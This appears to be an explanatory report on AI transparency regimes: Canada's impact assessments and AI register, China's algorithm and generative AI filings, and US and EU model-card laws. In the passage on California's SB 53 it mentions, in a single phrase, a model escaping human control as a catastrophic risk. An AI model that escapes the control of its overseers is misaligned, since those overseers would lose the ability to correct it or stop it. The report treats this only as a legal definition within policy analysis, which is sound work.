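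The register came out in November 2025. Das and colleagues coded all 409 entries and found that they came from 42 organisations, although the government has more than 200 departments and agencies. Twenty-five filings for 409 systems is about 6%. Das and colleagues also cite a separate list of 303 automated government tools, kept by the Starling Centre at Western University, of which only 4% (about 12) had a publicly available government assessment. Both percentages divide the filings by all known systems, but the right denominator is the systems that required a filing.

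### Many registered systems may be exempt

The directive applies to systems, such as visa triage tools, that make or support an administrative decision, meaning an official's decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The register also contains many programs that do work such as translating memos or searching a department's own documents, which the directive usually doesn't cover.

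Other exemptions depend on the system's age or owner. The directive's 2021 text (Government of Canada, 2021) excludes national security systems and covers only systems developed or procured after 1 April 2020. The age limit matters because federal bodies have used AI for decades (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Agents of Parliament, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner, were also exempt in 2024, when the Secretariat proposed to include them.

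A system still in development may owe nothing to the public yet, because a department has until launch to publish. That applies to 44% of the register, or about 180 systems. (Those within the directive's scope should still have an unpublished assessment from the design stage.)

Das and colleagues found that 86% of the systems in the register are meant for government employees, and they describe these as internal deployments for efficiency. This figure, the best known from the register, is a poor guide to which systems are exempt because it is based on who operates a system, not whom it affects. Employees operate the employment insurance model that closes claims without recalculating them, for example, but a wrong prediction costs a claimant money. The register lists that model, or one with the same description, among the systems for staff, along with a tool that highlights details for officers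 who decide whether an employer may hire foreign workers. Even a system that affects only employees may now need an AIA. Amendments in April 2023 extended the directive to internal services, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains, so it now covers a tool that helps choose whom a department hires.

The choice of denominator changes the result enormously:

| Systems counted | Approximate number | 25 filings as a share |
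|---|---|---|
| All systems in the register | 409 | 6% |
| Systems in production (39%) | 160 | 16% |
| Systems that use personal information (21.4%) | 88 | 28% |
| Systems in production that use personal information, if the two traits are unrelated | 34 | 74% |

None of these shares is a compliance rate. Some of the 25 filings cover systems no longer in use, such as ArriveCAN's document reader, and some cover more than one tool. Personal information is a rough stand-in for an administrative decision, since a decision about a company may involve none. About a quarter of the entries do not specify their data. The last row assumes that systems in production use personal information as often as other systems do. But the shares range from 6% to 74%, so the headline comparison proves little.

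Individual entries are more useful than the totals. Bitar and colleagues wrote that the directive was meant to cover any system that could influence an administrative decision, including one that reads text in a client's documents or produces a score for an eligibility decision. By that standard, several registered systems look like candidates for an AIA. One checks identity documents for people who apply for a social insurance number, another flags areas of concern for officers who carry out security screening, and a third, at the border agency, scores the risk of low-value courier packages. Each may already have an AIA or may be exempt because of its age or security role. The register fields that Das and colleagues list don't include one for an AIA, so a reader has to search a different website to find out.

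Before the register launched, the law professor Teresa Scassa suggested in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that it could link to each available AIA or, where an assessment is not public, indicate whether the system has been through one. She wrote that the assessments are meant to be available on the portal, adding "(and some are)".

Canada still gives researchers more to work with than countries such as Britain, where they have a register of filings but no separate list of systems. But the Canadian register is incomplete. Before its launch, a Treasury Board official said that there was no "full and complete list" of federal AI uses, according to a Canadian Press report carried by Global News. A page published by the OECD describes the first version as an early release that officials assembled from existing sources, including AIAs, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary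 questions. A system that no department had assessed, and that no journalist or MP had asked about, was therefore less likely to appear. For that reason, the register probably understates the number of missing assessments, even though a simple comparison of totals overstates it.

Chinook, a tool that IRCC uses to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits, shows how hard it is to tell whether a department has skipped an assessment. Lawyers and researchers have raised concerns about Chinook for years, yet Das and colleagues found no entry under that name. They could not tell whether officials had left it out deliberately or described it under another name. Its absence would be a serious omission if Chinook influences decisions and is recent enough for the rule to cover it. If IRCC built it before April 2020, the department may not have needed an AIA, and the problem would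 be the rule rather than IRCC's compliance.

### Late filings that broke no rule

For its first four years, the directive allowed departments to publish an AIA after launching the system. The 2021 text required them to complete the assessment before a system went into production and to release the results, but it set no deadline for the release. Bitar and colleagues reported that some departments had published after launch, and warned that this gap allowed them to wait until well into a system's life.

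Before April 2023, a department could publish its Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) after launching a system and still comply, though for people whose applications had already been processed, a late AIA was no better than none. The April 2023 amendments required departments to publish both the AIA and the findings of any peer review before launch, so a late filing after that date is a breach. Any study of timeliness therefore has to treat the two periods separately. It also needs to know when the department completed each assessment, published it and launched the system, but the portal supplies only the publication date.

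The portal also gives the date each record was last modified, but this does not show whether the AIA is up to date. The ArriveCAN record dates from October 2021 and was last modified in November 2024, long after the border measures had ended. Nobody had reason to reassess the app by then, so the change was probably administrative. IRCC's record for its visitor-record triage tool was released in October 2022 and modified in February 2025, which could mean a new assessment after a change to the tool, or a corrected link.

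Out-of-date assessments may be a bigger problem than missing ones, because a department that has filed once stays on the list of compliant bodies even if it later changes the system. Enforcing the directive's rule on updates would require a record of changes to each system, which the portal does not have.

### Do officials' explanations fit the numbers?

Bitar and colleagues gave three reasons for the low count of five. The directive did not cover older systems, departments had moved staff to the pandemic response, and many institutions may not have known about the directive or understood what it covered.

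The exemption for older systems explains missing AIAs well in the early years. In 2019–20, Shared Services Canada, the federal IT agency, counted more than 300 AI projects across the government, and most of those that went into use without an AIA may have been lawful because a department had bought or built them before the cut-off. The explanation becomes weaker each year. Das and colleagues found that development and deployment rose from 2022 onward, and the roughly 180 systems still in development in 2025 can hardly predate April 2020.

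The pandemic could explain why a department postponed its assessments, but the department still needed to complete them. The same review observed that the pandemic may have accelerated the government's use of AI, and ArriveCAN came out of the emergency. The pandemic explains little about the later years, although departments did publish more AIAs once it receded, about 17 between the third review and August 2024.

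Confusion about scope is a better-supported explanation for missing AIAs, because the officials could identify the word that caused it. The directive originally covered systems used to "recommend or make" an administrative decision. Some readers thought "recommend" required a large role in the decision, and concluded that tools with a smaller role were exempt. The officials proposed replacing it with "support". Their account implies that some departments skipped an AIA in good faith. It also implies that the missing filings were concentrated among tools that sort, score or summarise cases for a human decision-maker, whose influence is hardest for applicants to see.

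Nearly half of filings still come from IRCC even though the directive has become better known, which suggests that ignorance is not the main cause. Other departments may be neglecting the rule, or IRCC may make more of the decisions the directive covers. The register gives some support to the second explanation. The organisations with the most AI systems include the Canada School of Public Service, the National Research Council and Statistics Canada, which seldom decide whether an individual gets a permit or a benefit. The employment department is also among those with the most systems, but it does make such decisions, so its entries would be a better place to look for missing AIAs.

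The third review also contains a circular argument. The officials attribute the low count partly to departments that did not know they had to file, yet they also cite it as evidence that the government has been slow to automate its decisions. If some departments did not file, the number of filings could not show how many systems existed.

Lack of staff is a plausible cause at the centre of government, but less so in the departments. The rules used to require the Secretariat to review the directive every six months. One set of amendments took more than 18 months, so the responsible team was almost always working on a review and had less time to advise departments. The government has since moved to a review every two years. Departments can fill in the form quickly, and they need the much longer peer review only after the form is complete. A staff shortage could therefore explain a late AIA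 better than a missing one.

Security can justify some gaps in the register, but not all of them. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool, which flags high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other registered system. Publishing the exact threshold for a match could help smugglers, but disclosing whether an officer must review a match before acting on it seems less likely to help them. The government also can't argue that the tool's existence is secret, because it listed the tool in a public register.

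None of this evidence shows a department that knew it had to file and refused. Research Money's account of the Globe and Mail report includes a possible case, in which the defence department had carried out neither a privacy assessment nor an algorithmic one. But the directive then excluded national security systems and internal services such as recruitment, so the omission may have been lawful, depending on what the system did. The government's compliance rules allow responses ranging from extra training to financial penalties for individuals, but at the time of the third review the Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action under the directive. This could equally mean that there were no serious breaches or that nobody was looking for them.

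### A perfect score for compliance

In September 2023 an MP asked every department which AIAs it had conducted, when it completed them, what levels they produced and whether anyone had found it in breach of the directive. In its reply, contained in its *CIMM* (2023), Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) listed seven published AIAs and said nobody had found the department or any employee non-compliant. It also said it had received "a perfect score" on the relevant questions in the latest Management Accountability Framework report, part of the government's assessment of how well departments are run.

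The reply does not include the questions, identify who answered them or mention whether anyone checked the answers against IRCC's systems, so the score may itself have been a self-assessment. The Secretariat's later plans suggest that verification was weak across the government. A year after IRCC's reply, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) set a goal to "increase and verify departmental compliance". It proposed that, before a system launches, a senior official in the department sign a report confirming that it meets the directive and send the report to the Secretariat. The Secretariat would have had little need for such a report if it had already been checking each system.

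IRCC's own list cannot confirm the score because it gives publication dates, not the completion dates the MP had asked for, and omits launch dates. Readers therefore cannot tell whether IRCC assessed any of the seven systems in time. A perfect score was also easier to earn than it would be today, because IRCC published six of the seven AIAs before the April 2023 amendments, when the directive neither set a deadline for publication nor required departments to publish peer reviews.

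The list also does not show which systems were exempt. To verify full compliance, an auditor would need a list of every tool IRCC uses in its decisions, including those it decided did not need an AIA, and the reason for each exemption. Seven good filings could mean that IRCC complied fully or that it failed to file for several other systems.

All seven AIAs have the same rating, Level II. Four of the systems use AI and three do not, and they handle matters as different as visitor visas, privately sponsored refugees and the detection of fraud trends. The shared rating may be right, since each tool helps with a similar kind of decision and Level II is a broad band, but it cannot help anyone decide which of the seven to examine first.

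The same document includes a reply from the Immigration and Refugee Board, an independent tribunal that hears refugee claims. The Board said it had conducted no AIAs and had bought no AI or automated decision services between March 2019 and September 2023. This reply is more informative than an empty search result, although it does not rule out a tool built in-house. Most of the organisations without a published AIA have made no comparable public statement, or at least none that a reader of the portal would find.

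The signed reports the Secretariat proposed would add such a statement for every system a department regards as covered, and the Secretariat would publish an annual summary. Signing would also give a named official a reason to ask whether the AIA exists, but that official would be vouching for their own program. A department that had wrongly decided the directive did not apply would have no report to sign, so the proposal would do least about these mistakes, which are the hardest to find.

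### What the register entries leave out

Das and colleagues compared each entry with a framework for studying algorithms in public services, which covers the algorithm, the bureaucratic process around it, and the discretion of the people who use it. They found that the entries describe the algorithm in some detail but cover process and discretion poorly. Departments report technical capabilities and expected time savings. They seldom explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output, what happens when an officer disagrees with it, or how often it is wrong.

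Entries differ in how they treat error. Some describe the system as a pilot or an experiment, which signals that its performance is uncertain. Others stress accuracy and reliability even where mistakes are likely. The entry for the social insurance number tool refers to automated processing "when certain criteria are met", which hides the hard cases, such as a blurred photograph or a new type of forgery. A third group mentions no limitations, including for systems that classify or summarise cases. By contrast, the entry for ProteBee, a document-analysis tool, is specific about efficiency, with a target of cutting processing time by at least 50%.

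Descriptions of data are often too vague to check. About 24% of entries do not specify their data practices, and many others contain only a phrase such as "internal documents" or "data from SharePoint" (a Microsoft file-sharing product). Such phrases could describe almost any office program, so they count as boilerplate even though the field is filled in.

Outside suppliers make the problem worse. They developed 38% of the systems, including 46 from Microsoft. For some of these products, such as an airport scanner that detects prohibited items, the register gives few details about the data or the users. The department may not have the information itself. Bitar and colleagues noted that federal guidance encourages departments to consult vendors when completing an AIA, which would help if the vendor cooperated.

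The researchers studied the register and not the systems themselves, so they had no access to undocumented tools, informal workarounds or the daily practice of frontline staff. A department may train its officers well even if its entry does not mention training, but the researchers found that the public cannot tell from the entry whether it does.

It is also unclear who is responsible for the thin entries. Das and colleagues attribute the omissions to the register's design, and they have a strong case on training and discretion, since the fields they list cover neither. An empty data field looks more like a department's failure. But officials compiled the first version from documents that departments had written for other purposes, so in some cases nobody may have asked the department for the missing information. The register is therefore better evidence of what the government had on file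 in 2025 than of how carefully departments answer when asked.

AIAs contain more than register entries, but they can be thin for similar reasons. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined a completed AIA and found little discussion of why the system might cause harm. Yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes were very high, gave the department no room to elaborate. The mitigation questions covered whether the department had documented a process for unexpected impacts, but not the design choices that might cause them. A department could therefore answer every question truthfully without explaining how the system might fail.

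To get fuller answers, the fourth review proposed several questions that call for more explanation, including a description of the department's model. More text is not always more information, as the repeated passages in the employment insurance AIA showed. A longer form cannot prevent such padding, but a peer reviewer can object to it. The Government of Canada's (2025) review guide asks experts to examine the AIA and its supporting documents for the integrity of their content and for technical and ethical problems. Experience inside departments may matter as much as peer review. IT departments often handled the early AIAs, and federal officials told the World Privacy Forum that quality improves when lawyers and specialists in the service take part. They cited IRCC, whose assessments had become more complete in this way.

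The government has promised a second version of the register by the end of 2026 that reflects users' comments, and it held a public consultation between January and March. The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* reported "substantial progress" in June. It describes a planned register that would include how each model was trained, how the department checks quality and looks for bias, and who is accountable. Those fields would cover many of the omissions that Das and colleagues found. Departments would have to supply most of the answers, because few exist in the sources used for the first version.

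## What do China's algorithm filings show, and what do they leave out?

Canada's register lacks details partly because officials had never collected them. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), does collect such details but publishes only a small part of them. It runs two compulsory filing procedures. The algorithm filing began in March 2022 with recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in feeds or search results. The generative AI filing grew out of the July 2023 rules on chatbots and image generators, and officials test each service before it can pass.

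### A filing that is mostly paperwork

Companies file their algorithms on the CAC's website. According to the *Guangzhou Guide to Algorithm Filing, Large-Model Filing and Registration*, a city government's instructions for local firms, a company first registers its own details and waits for officials to approve them. It then describes the algorithm and the product that uses it, and submits four documents: a letter of commitment, a statement on how it carries out its safety responsibilities, a self-assessment of the algorithm's security, and the text it proposes to publish.

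The legal requirements are light. A provider must file within ten working days of starting the service, which is later than the pre-launch filing that Pi and colleagues describe. If the documents are complete, the regulator must accept and publish the filing. If not, it must tell the provider to supply what is missing. Neither rule mentions testing the algorithm. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, found that this filing is relatively easy and largely a formality.

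Companies have trouble working out whether they need to file. The duty applies to services with "public opinion properties or social mobilisation capabilities", a phrase that the 2022 rules do not define. Liu (2025), in *A Review of the Dilemma Faced by Algorithmic Recommendation Service Regarding Filing Obligations*, explains that firms have to use a definition from a separate rule on security assessments. That rule lists forums, chat groups, short videos, live streams, mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one) and "information sharing", and ends with a general clause about channels for public expression. Almost any app with a comment section could fit, but a company that wants to avoid filing can still argue that its product only recommends goods to shoppers.

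### Testing before launch

The generative AI filing passes through two levels of government. In Guangzhou, a company asks the provincial office of the CAC for the form, evaluates its own service and submits its documents along with test accounts. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the service. If the service does not pass, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model in response to the office's comments, then submits again. If it passes, the national office conducts a second review and another technical evaluation. A company whose service fails at this stage has to start the filing over, and one whose service passes receives a filing number.

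The documents include a security assessment report, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company also provides two kinds of test account, one with its moderation measures on and one with them off. An official can put the same question to both to see whether the model itself refuses a forbidden request or a filter catches it. The difference matters if people can later reach the model without going through the filter.

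Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether the company or the regulator starts the process, and about whether provincial offices run tests or just forward documents to Beijing. Under the Guangzhou instructions, companies in Guangdong province start the process and the provincial office runs tests, but other provinces may work differently. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced the tests to other agencies, which Bit Wise could not identify. The state has published detailed technical guidelines for the labelling rules, keyword lists and test questions, so companies can prepare for much of the examination, but there is no official account of what the testers ask.

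Applications that call an already filed model through an API (a connection that lets one program use another) can use a lighter process called registration. The company still provides test accounts and needs a number from the authorities, but it does not submit a security assessment report. This is sensible when a shop adds a filed chatbot to its customer service page, but riskier when the application changes how people use the model. For example, a developer could turn a general model into a companion for lonely teenagers, an audience the original assessment might not have covered. Some firms may not realise that they need to register. Zhu and Lü (2026) write in *Has Your Company Filed Its AI?* that firms often underestimate the question of whether they can launch as soon as they have connected to a model.

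### One public entry beside the confidential file

The CAC published its first thirty algorithm filings in August 2022. Most consisted of a single page with six short fields, including the algorithm's basic principles and its operating mechanism. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, give the example of "hot search", the list of popular topics on the social media platform Weibo. In paraphrase, the entry gives this rule:

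popularity of a topic = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

Readers can learn very little about the ranking from the rule. If one topic's three popularity scores add up to 900 and another's add up to 500, the first ranks higher when both have a coefficient of 1. If the first topic's coefficient is 0.5 instead, its score falls to 450 and the second ranks higher. A reader who doesn't know how Weibo sets the coefficient or measures the three kinds of popularity can't predict or check the order. Sheehan and Du remark that someone with no knowledge of the algorithm could more or less have guessed the description.

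They also studied the filing system's user manual, whose screenshots show some of what companies submit in confidence.

| Subject | Public entry | Confidential filing |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | A short general description, such as Weibo's formula | A further section on "algorithm strategy" |
| Training data | Not published | The name and source of every dataset, whether open-source or the company's own |
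| Personal data | Not published | Whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information |
| Risks | Not published | The security self-assessment, plus a section on risks and their prevention |

Sheehan and Du concluded that companies do not have to include the algorithm or its code in the confidential filing. The self-assessment could be cursory or comprehensive, since the manual shows where to upload it but not what it must contain. Officials may also struggle to use what they receive. At one meeting, employees of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had to explain their technology to the CAC with metaphors and simplified language.

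Liu makes much the same criticism three years later. The rules do not list which parts of a filing a company must publish, so each provider largely decides for itself, and the public gets little it can use. Both judgements come from reading the entries and the rules, and neither work measures how much wording the entries share. They are therefore better evidence that the entries are vague than that companies copy from one another. Weibo's formula is vague enough to fit any platform with search and sharing features, so it is boilerplate even if Weibo did not copy it.

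For generative AI, the public learns mainly that a service has passed. The CAC lists the filed services, and each application has to display its model's name and its filing or registration number, but not any test results. A user who wants those has to look for them in a model card, if the developer has voluntarily published one.

### How many services have passed

The CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services (September–October 2026)* (2026) gives totals of 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications as of 31 October.

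| Period | New filings | Total filings | New registrations | Total registrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2025 | | 748 | | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 796 | 46 | 481 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 868 | 49 | 530 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 988 | 68 | 598 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 1,112 | 133 | 731 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 1,245 | 224 | 955 |

The pace of filings has risen. The CAC added 446 in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 497 in the first ten months of 2026. Filings began slowly in 2026. Digital Policy Alert recorded 48 for January and February in *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and 72 for March and April. Registrations then overtook filings in July and August, according to figures in Yicai's *124 New Generative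 AI Services Completed Filing in July and August* (2026).

These totals count approvals, so they may include services that have since closed. The 748 filings at the end of 2025 plus the 497 new ones make exactly 1,245, so the CAC has subtracted nothing for closed services or cancelled filings, although the rules provide for cancellation.

Filings under the older algorithm procedure are counted separately. According to Liu, those for "deep synthesis" algorithms, which generate or alter content, had reached 940 by April 2024. Adding the two counts would overstate the number of products because the same product can appear several times. Baidu, for instance, filed its Ernie model once as the provider of a consumer app and again as a supplier of technology to businesses. As Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) read the rules in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a product that combines generative AI with a search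 algorithm and a ranking algorithm needs a generative AI filing for the first part and algorithm filings for the other two. Bit Wise says the generative part itself usually goes through both procedures, one after the other. Since specialist lawyers describe the overlap differently, companies probably do too.

### Why nobody can calculate a failure rate

The CAC publicly lists only the services that pass. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it can adjust its model and try again.

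Suppose 100 companies apply, and those rejected reapply in the next round. If officials accept 40% of submissions in each round, 40 companies will have passed after the first round, 64 after the second, and about 92 after the fifth. If officials accept 90% in each round, 99 will have passed after the second. Given enough rounds, the two lists of approved companies look nearly identical, even though officials initially considered most of the services in the first case unfit for release. The lists also omit companies that gave up.

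Comparing the filings with an outside list of models doesn't give a pass rate. In May 2024 the news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which about 45%, or some 137, had completed the filing. But academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to release them to the public. If none of those 60 had filed, the share among the remaining 245 would be 56%. Some of the 245 that hadn't completed the filing may have been waiting for a decision, and some may have served only business customers.

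The time a filing takes would be a useful substitute if the authorities published it in full. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that the average had fallen to two months and that the city had 216 filed models, according to GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city also offers companies one-to-one guidance. Shorter waits could mean that companies arrive better prepared, officials help them more, or the tests have become easier. If the average covers only completed filings, it leaves out the companies that have been revising the longest.

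### A registration or a licence?

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy have given conflicting accounts of the generative AI procedure. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that, according to lawyers, many AI firms only had to register their security assessments with local offices of the CAC and did not need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators had turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. Either way, an entry in the register proves that the company submitted its documents. If registration works as a licence, the entry also proves that an official examined the system and could have refused it.

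The written rules support Zhang's description. The 2023 measures require providers to carry out a security assessment and complete the algorithm filing that already existed for recommendation algorithms. A company could make that filing after launch. The measures do not announce a new permit. Zhang's description also fits the older procedure, which still exists.

What happens in practice supports Sheehan's view, at least for new models. Under the Guangzhou instructions, a company receives a filing number only if it passes two rounds of official testing. Bit Wise, who had set out to resolve this disagreement, concluded that regulators can examine generative AI products before launch and keep them offline. App stores have since made it harder to do without a filing number. During the 2026 clean-up campaign, Huawei added a check of generative AI filings to its store's review, so an app without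 a filing can lose access to the store's customers even if no official contacts the developer.

Sheehan's description is therefore the better one for a company that launches its own chatbot. It is less accurate for the growing number of applications that use an already filed model, which made up 63% of new entries in September and October 2026. These applications still need official approval, but local offices handle them and nobody asks for a security assessment. The CAC may have wanted this result. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling with the number of filings and was considering reserving the thorough procedure for high-risk models. That August, the head of the CAC publicly promised to lower the cost of filing.

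### 14,000 products, and no count of the unfiled

The CAC also checks whether AI products break the rules after launch. In a campaign that began in April 2025, it dealt with more than 3,500 products by June, according to Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April*. The main targets were face-swapping, voice-cloning and unlabelled AI content. CGTN's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reported that a second campaign, which began in April 2026, also examined whether large models had been registered. By 6 July, officials had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, according to Xinhua's *Central Cyberspace Office Carries Out Phase One of the Campaign Against AI Misuse* (2026).

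MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) describes all 14,000 products as removed. The Chinese statement gives the same figure but uses a broader verb, *chuzhi*, which means "to deal with". It uses the specific term for taking a product off sale only for smaller groups, such as 1,300 items of AI merchandise. Some of the 14,000 products may therefore have received a warning or an order to make changes.

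The statement lists failure to file first among the campaign's targets, but it does not separate unfiled products from filed ones with other violations. The registry totals give a rough minimum for the number of unfiled products. TMTPost's *988 Generative AI Services Had Completed Filing by 30 June* (2026) reports that China had 988 filed services and 598 registered applications at the end of June, or 1,586 in all. Even if officials had acted against all of them, more than 12,400 of the 14,000 products, or 89%, would have had no entry of their own in either list.

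The calculation shows that the campaign mostly dealt with products whose risks no public filing described individually. It does not show that 89% of the products were unlawful for lack of a filing. A single filed platform can host thousands of user-built agents, and the same service can appear as a website and as several apps. Other products may have been outside the filing rules.

Companies completed 68 registrations in May and June, 133 in the next two months and 224 in the two after that, while the campaign and the app stores were checking for registration numbers. The rise could mean that many applications were registering late, or only that developers were launching more of them. The CAC could settle this by publishing each application's launch date next to its registration date.

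### Does passing predict good behaviour?

Some filed services have needed correction. Liu names Baidu's Ernie Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen among the services on the CAC's April 2024 filing list. Yangchengpai's *Regulator Presses Doubao, Yuanbao, Qianwen and Other Models to Make Corrections* (2026) reports that in September 2026 regulators pressed the operators of Ernie Bot, Qianwen and two other leading chatbots, Doubao and Yuanbao, to inspect their services and get better at blocking content harmful to minors. The filing process concentrates on harmful content. The regulators' action was an instruction to improve, not a penalty. It could mean that the original tests had missed weaknesses, that the models had changed since then, or that regulators had raised their standards.

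Punishments are hard to connect to the register. In the second phase of the campaign, officials dealt with about 2,400 more websites and apps. Xinhua's *Central Cyberspace Office Carries Out Phase Two of the Campaign Against AI Misuse* (2026) describes several platforms whose AI agents had produced obscene material or content harmful to minors, and lists warnings, fines, removal and closure as the sanctions for those that refused to change. But the statement replaces parts of the platforms' names with asterisks, so a parent could not reliably look up whether one of them had passed the CAC's tests.

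The founder of Alien Chat, an AI companion app, faces prosecution over pornographic content the app generated. Yin and colleagues cite the case in a warning about unfiled services but do not say whether Alien Chat had filed.

Even a complete list of punished services would not give the likelihood ratio needed to measure how well the CAC's tests predict behavior. The register lists only services that passed, and leaves out those that officials judged unsafe. Unfiled services would be a poor substitute because they probably come from smaller companies with fewer moderators, so they might misbehave more often even if the tests had no predictive value. Regulators also stay in contact with providers after launch, according to Bit Wise. If filed services behave well, that supervision may be a bigger reason than the tests.

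A pass is even weaker evidence about dangers other than forbidden content. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content security would be central to the tests. A chatbot could refuse every politically sensitive question and still give dangerous medical advice or help someone write a computer virus. Yin and colleagues list accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight among the subjects that companies must cover in their two filings, so the regulator should at least receive some documents on these. The 2026 campaign touched on cybersecurity, and Xinhua credits the developer MiniMax with detecting and blocking attempts to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software. Xinhua's account is an official one, and it includes no figure for the attempts that got through.

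### What Chinese legal scholars would change

Chinese lawyers cannot agree on what a filing is in law. Liu sorts the existing views into four:

| View | What acceptance of a filing means |
|---|---|
| Licence | The company may now offer the service |
| Confirmation | The state vouches for the company's status, and others may rely on it |
| Notification | The company has informed the state, which must accept complete documents |
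| Factual act | The state has collected and stored information for later supervision, with no direct effect on anyone's rights |

The choice among these views determines who bears the blame when a filed algorithm causes harm. If a filing were a licence or a confirmation, a company could argue that the state had approved its system. Under the other two views, the company stays fully responsible. Liu prefers the fourth view because officials check the form of the documents and not their substance. That fairly describes the algorithm filing, but not the generative AI procedure, in which officials test the product and can withhold the filing number.

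Liu also objects that every company must give the same general information on the forms, whatever the risk of its algorithm, so the questions are the same for a program that schedules deliveries as for one that ranks the news. Liu proposes sorting algorithms by risk, connection to the public interest, how easily people can explain them and the company's compliance record, with closer review for the more worrying ones. For disclosure, Liu suggests a fixed list of what companies may keep secret, levels of openness that depend on risk, and a channel for complaints from the public.

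Some of these proposals conflict. Liu rejects the licence view partly because a barrier to entry would hold back technology, but also calls for strict review and firm approval before launch, which would create such a barrier. Another proposal would let companies use algorithms they developed themselves without filing or disclosure, if the algorithms were explainable. Large platforms build many of their own algorithms, so if they could also judge whether those were explainable, the exemption could remove some of the country's most influential systems from the register.

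*Generative AI Algorithm Filing: Its Present State and Possible Paths*, a second Chinese study, puts more of the blame on the authorities, finding that they do not fully perform their duties in the filing process and that the supporting rules are incomplete. It recommends giving authorities a clear duty to receive and review documents, telling companies clearly what to correct, and sharing filing information between government departments. It also proposes adjusting supervision to each company's record and adding random inspections with published results.

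Random inspections would be the best way to test whether a filing indicates compliance, because they would include services that had caused no scandal. If inspectors chose 100 of the 1,245 filed services at random and found serious faults in ten, the true share among all filed services would probably be between about 5% and 18%. The inspectors would have to publish the faults they found and the number of services they examined, without redacting names.

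## How complete and timely are AI labs' model cards and safety reports?

China's internet regulator tests chatbots before launch but does not publish the results. American and European AI labs run most tests of their models themselves and publish results in model cards or system cards, some more than 100 pages long. These documents contain far more information than a Chinese register entry, but readers can rarely repeat the tests, and the law requires only a small part of what the most detailed cards contain.

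### What labs must publish

In early December 2026, California's SB 53 was the only comprehensive US state law in force on these reports. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Every developer above that level must publish a transparency report with each new model. The text archived by AGORA lists seven required items, none of them about risk: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it produces, its intended uses, and any restrictions on its use. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

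The law counts a risk as "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed without human supervision, or a model's escape from control. A card can therefore comply without covering racial bias, privacy or harm to individual users. A very short card can also comply, because the law sets no minimum length or test method. For example, a developer could report that it tested for weapons risks, found the model below its own threshold and used no outside evaluators.

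The labs were already publishing much of this information. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's review of American and foreign AI legislation, found that the state bills that became law mirror industry practice, while more demanding ones failed. The law's main effect may be to keep labs from ending these disclosures.

| Rules | In force | What the public gets | What the regulator gets | Maximum penalty |
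|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A transparency report at launch; the safety framework | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same as in California | Private periodic reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | As in California, with summaries in machine-readable form; from 2028, a redacted audit report | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
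| EU AI Act and code of practice | Code since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | A summary of training data | Safety frameworks and their updates; private periodic reports | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended act copies California's framework requirements and mirrors its transparency report, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The original limits were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, and the new ones are $1 million and $3 million. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold,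 the new maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Illinois requires an annual outside audit, which could improve the reports. Companies must also supply their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, which would make it much easier to compare companies' answers. Lawyers disagree about when the transparency reports become mandatory. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, gives January 2028. But the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies that date only to the framework and the audit, so the reports appear to be due from January 2027. The disagreement may matter little, since California already requires a very similar report from the same companies.

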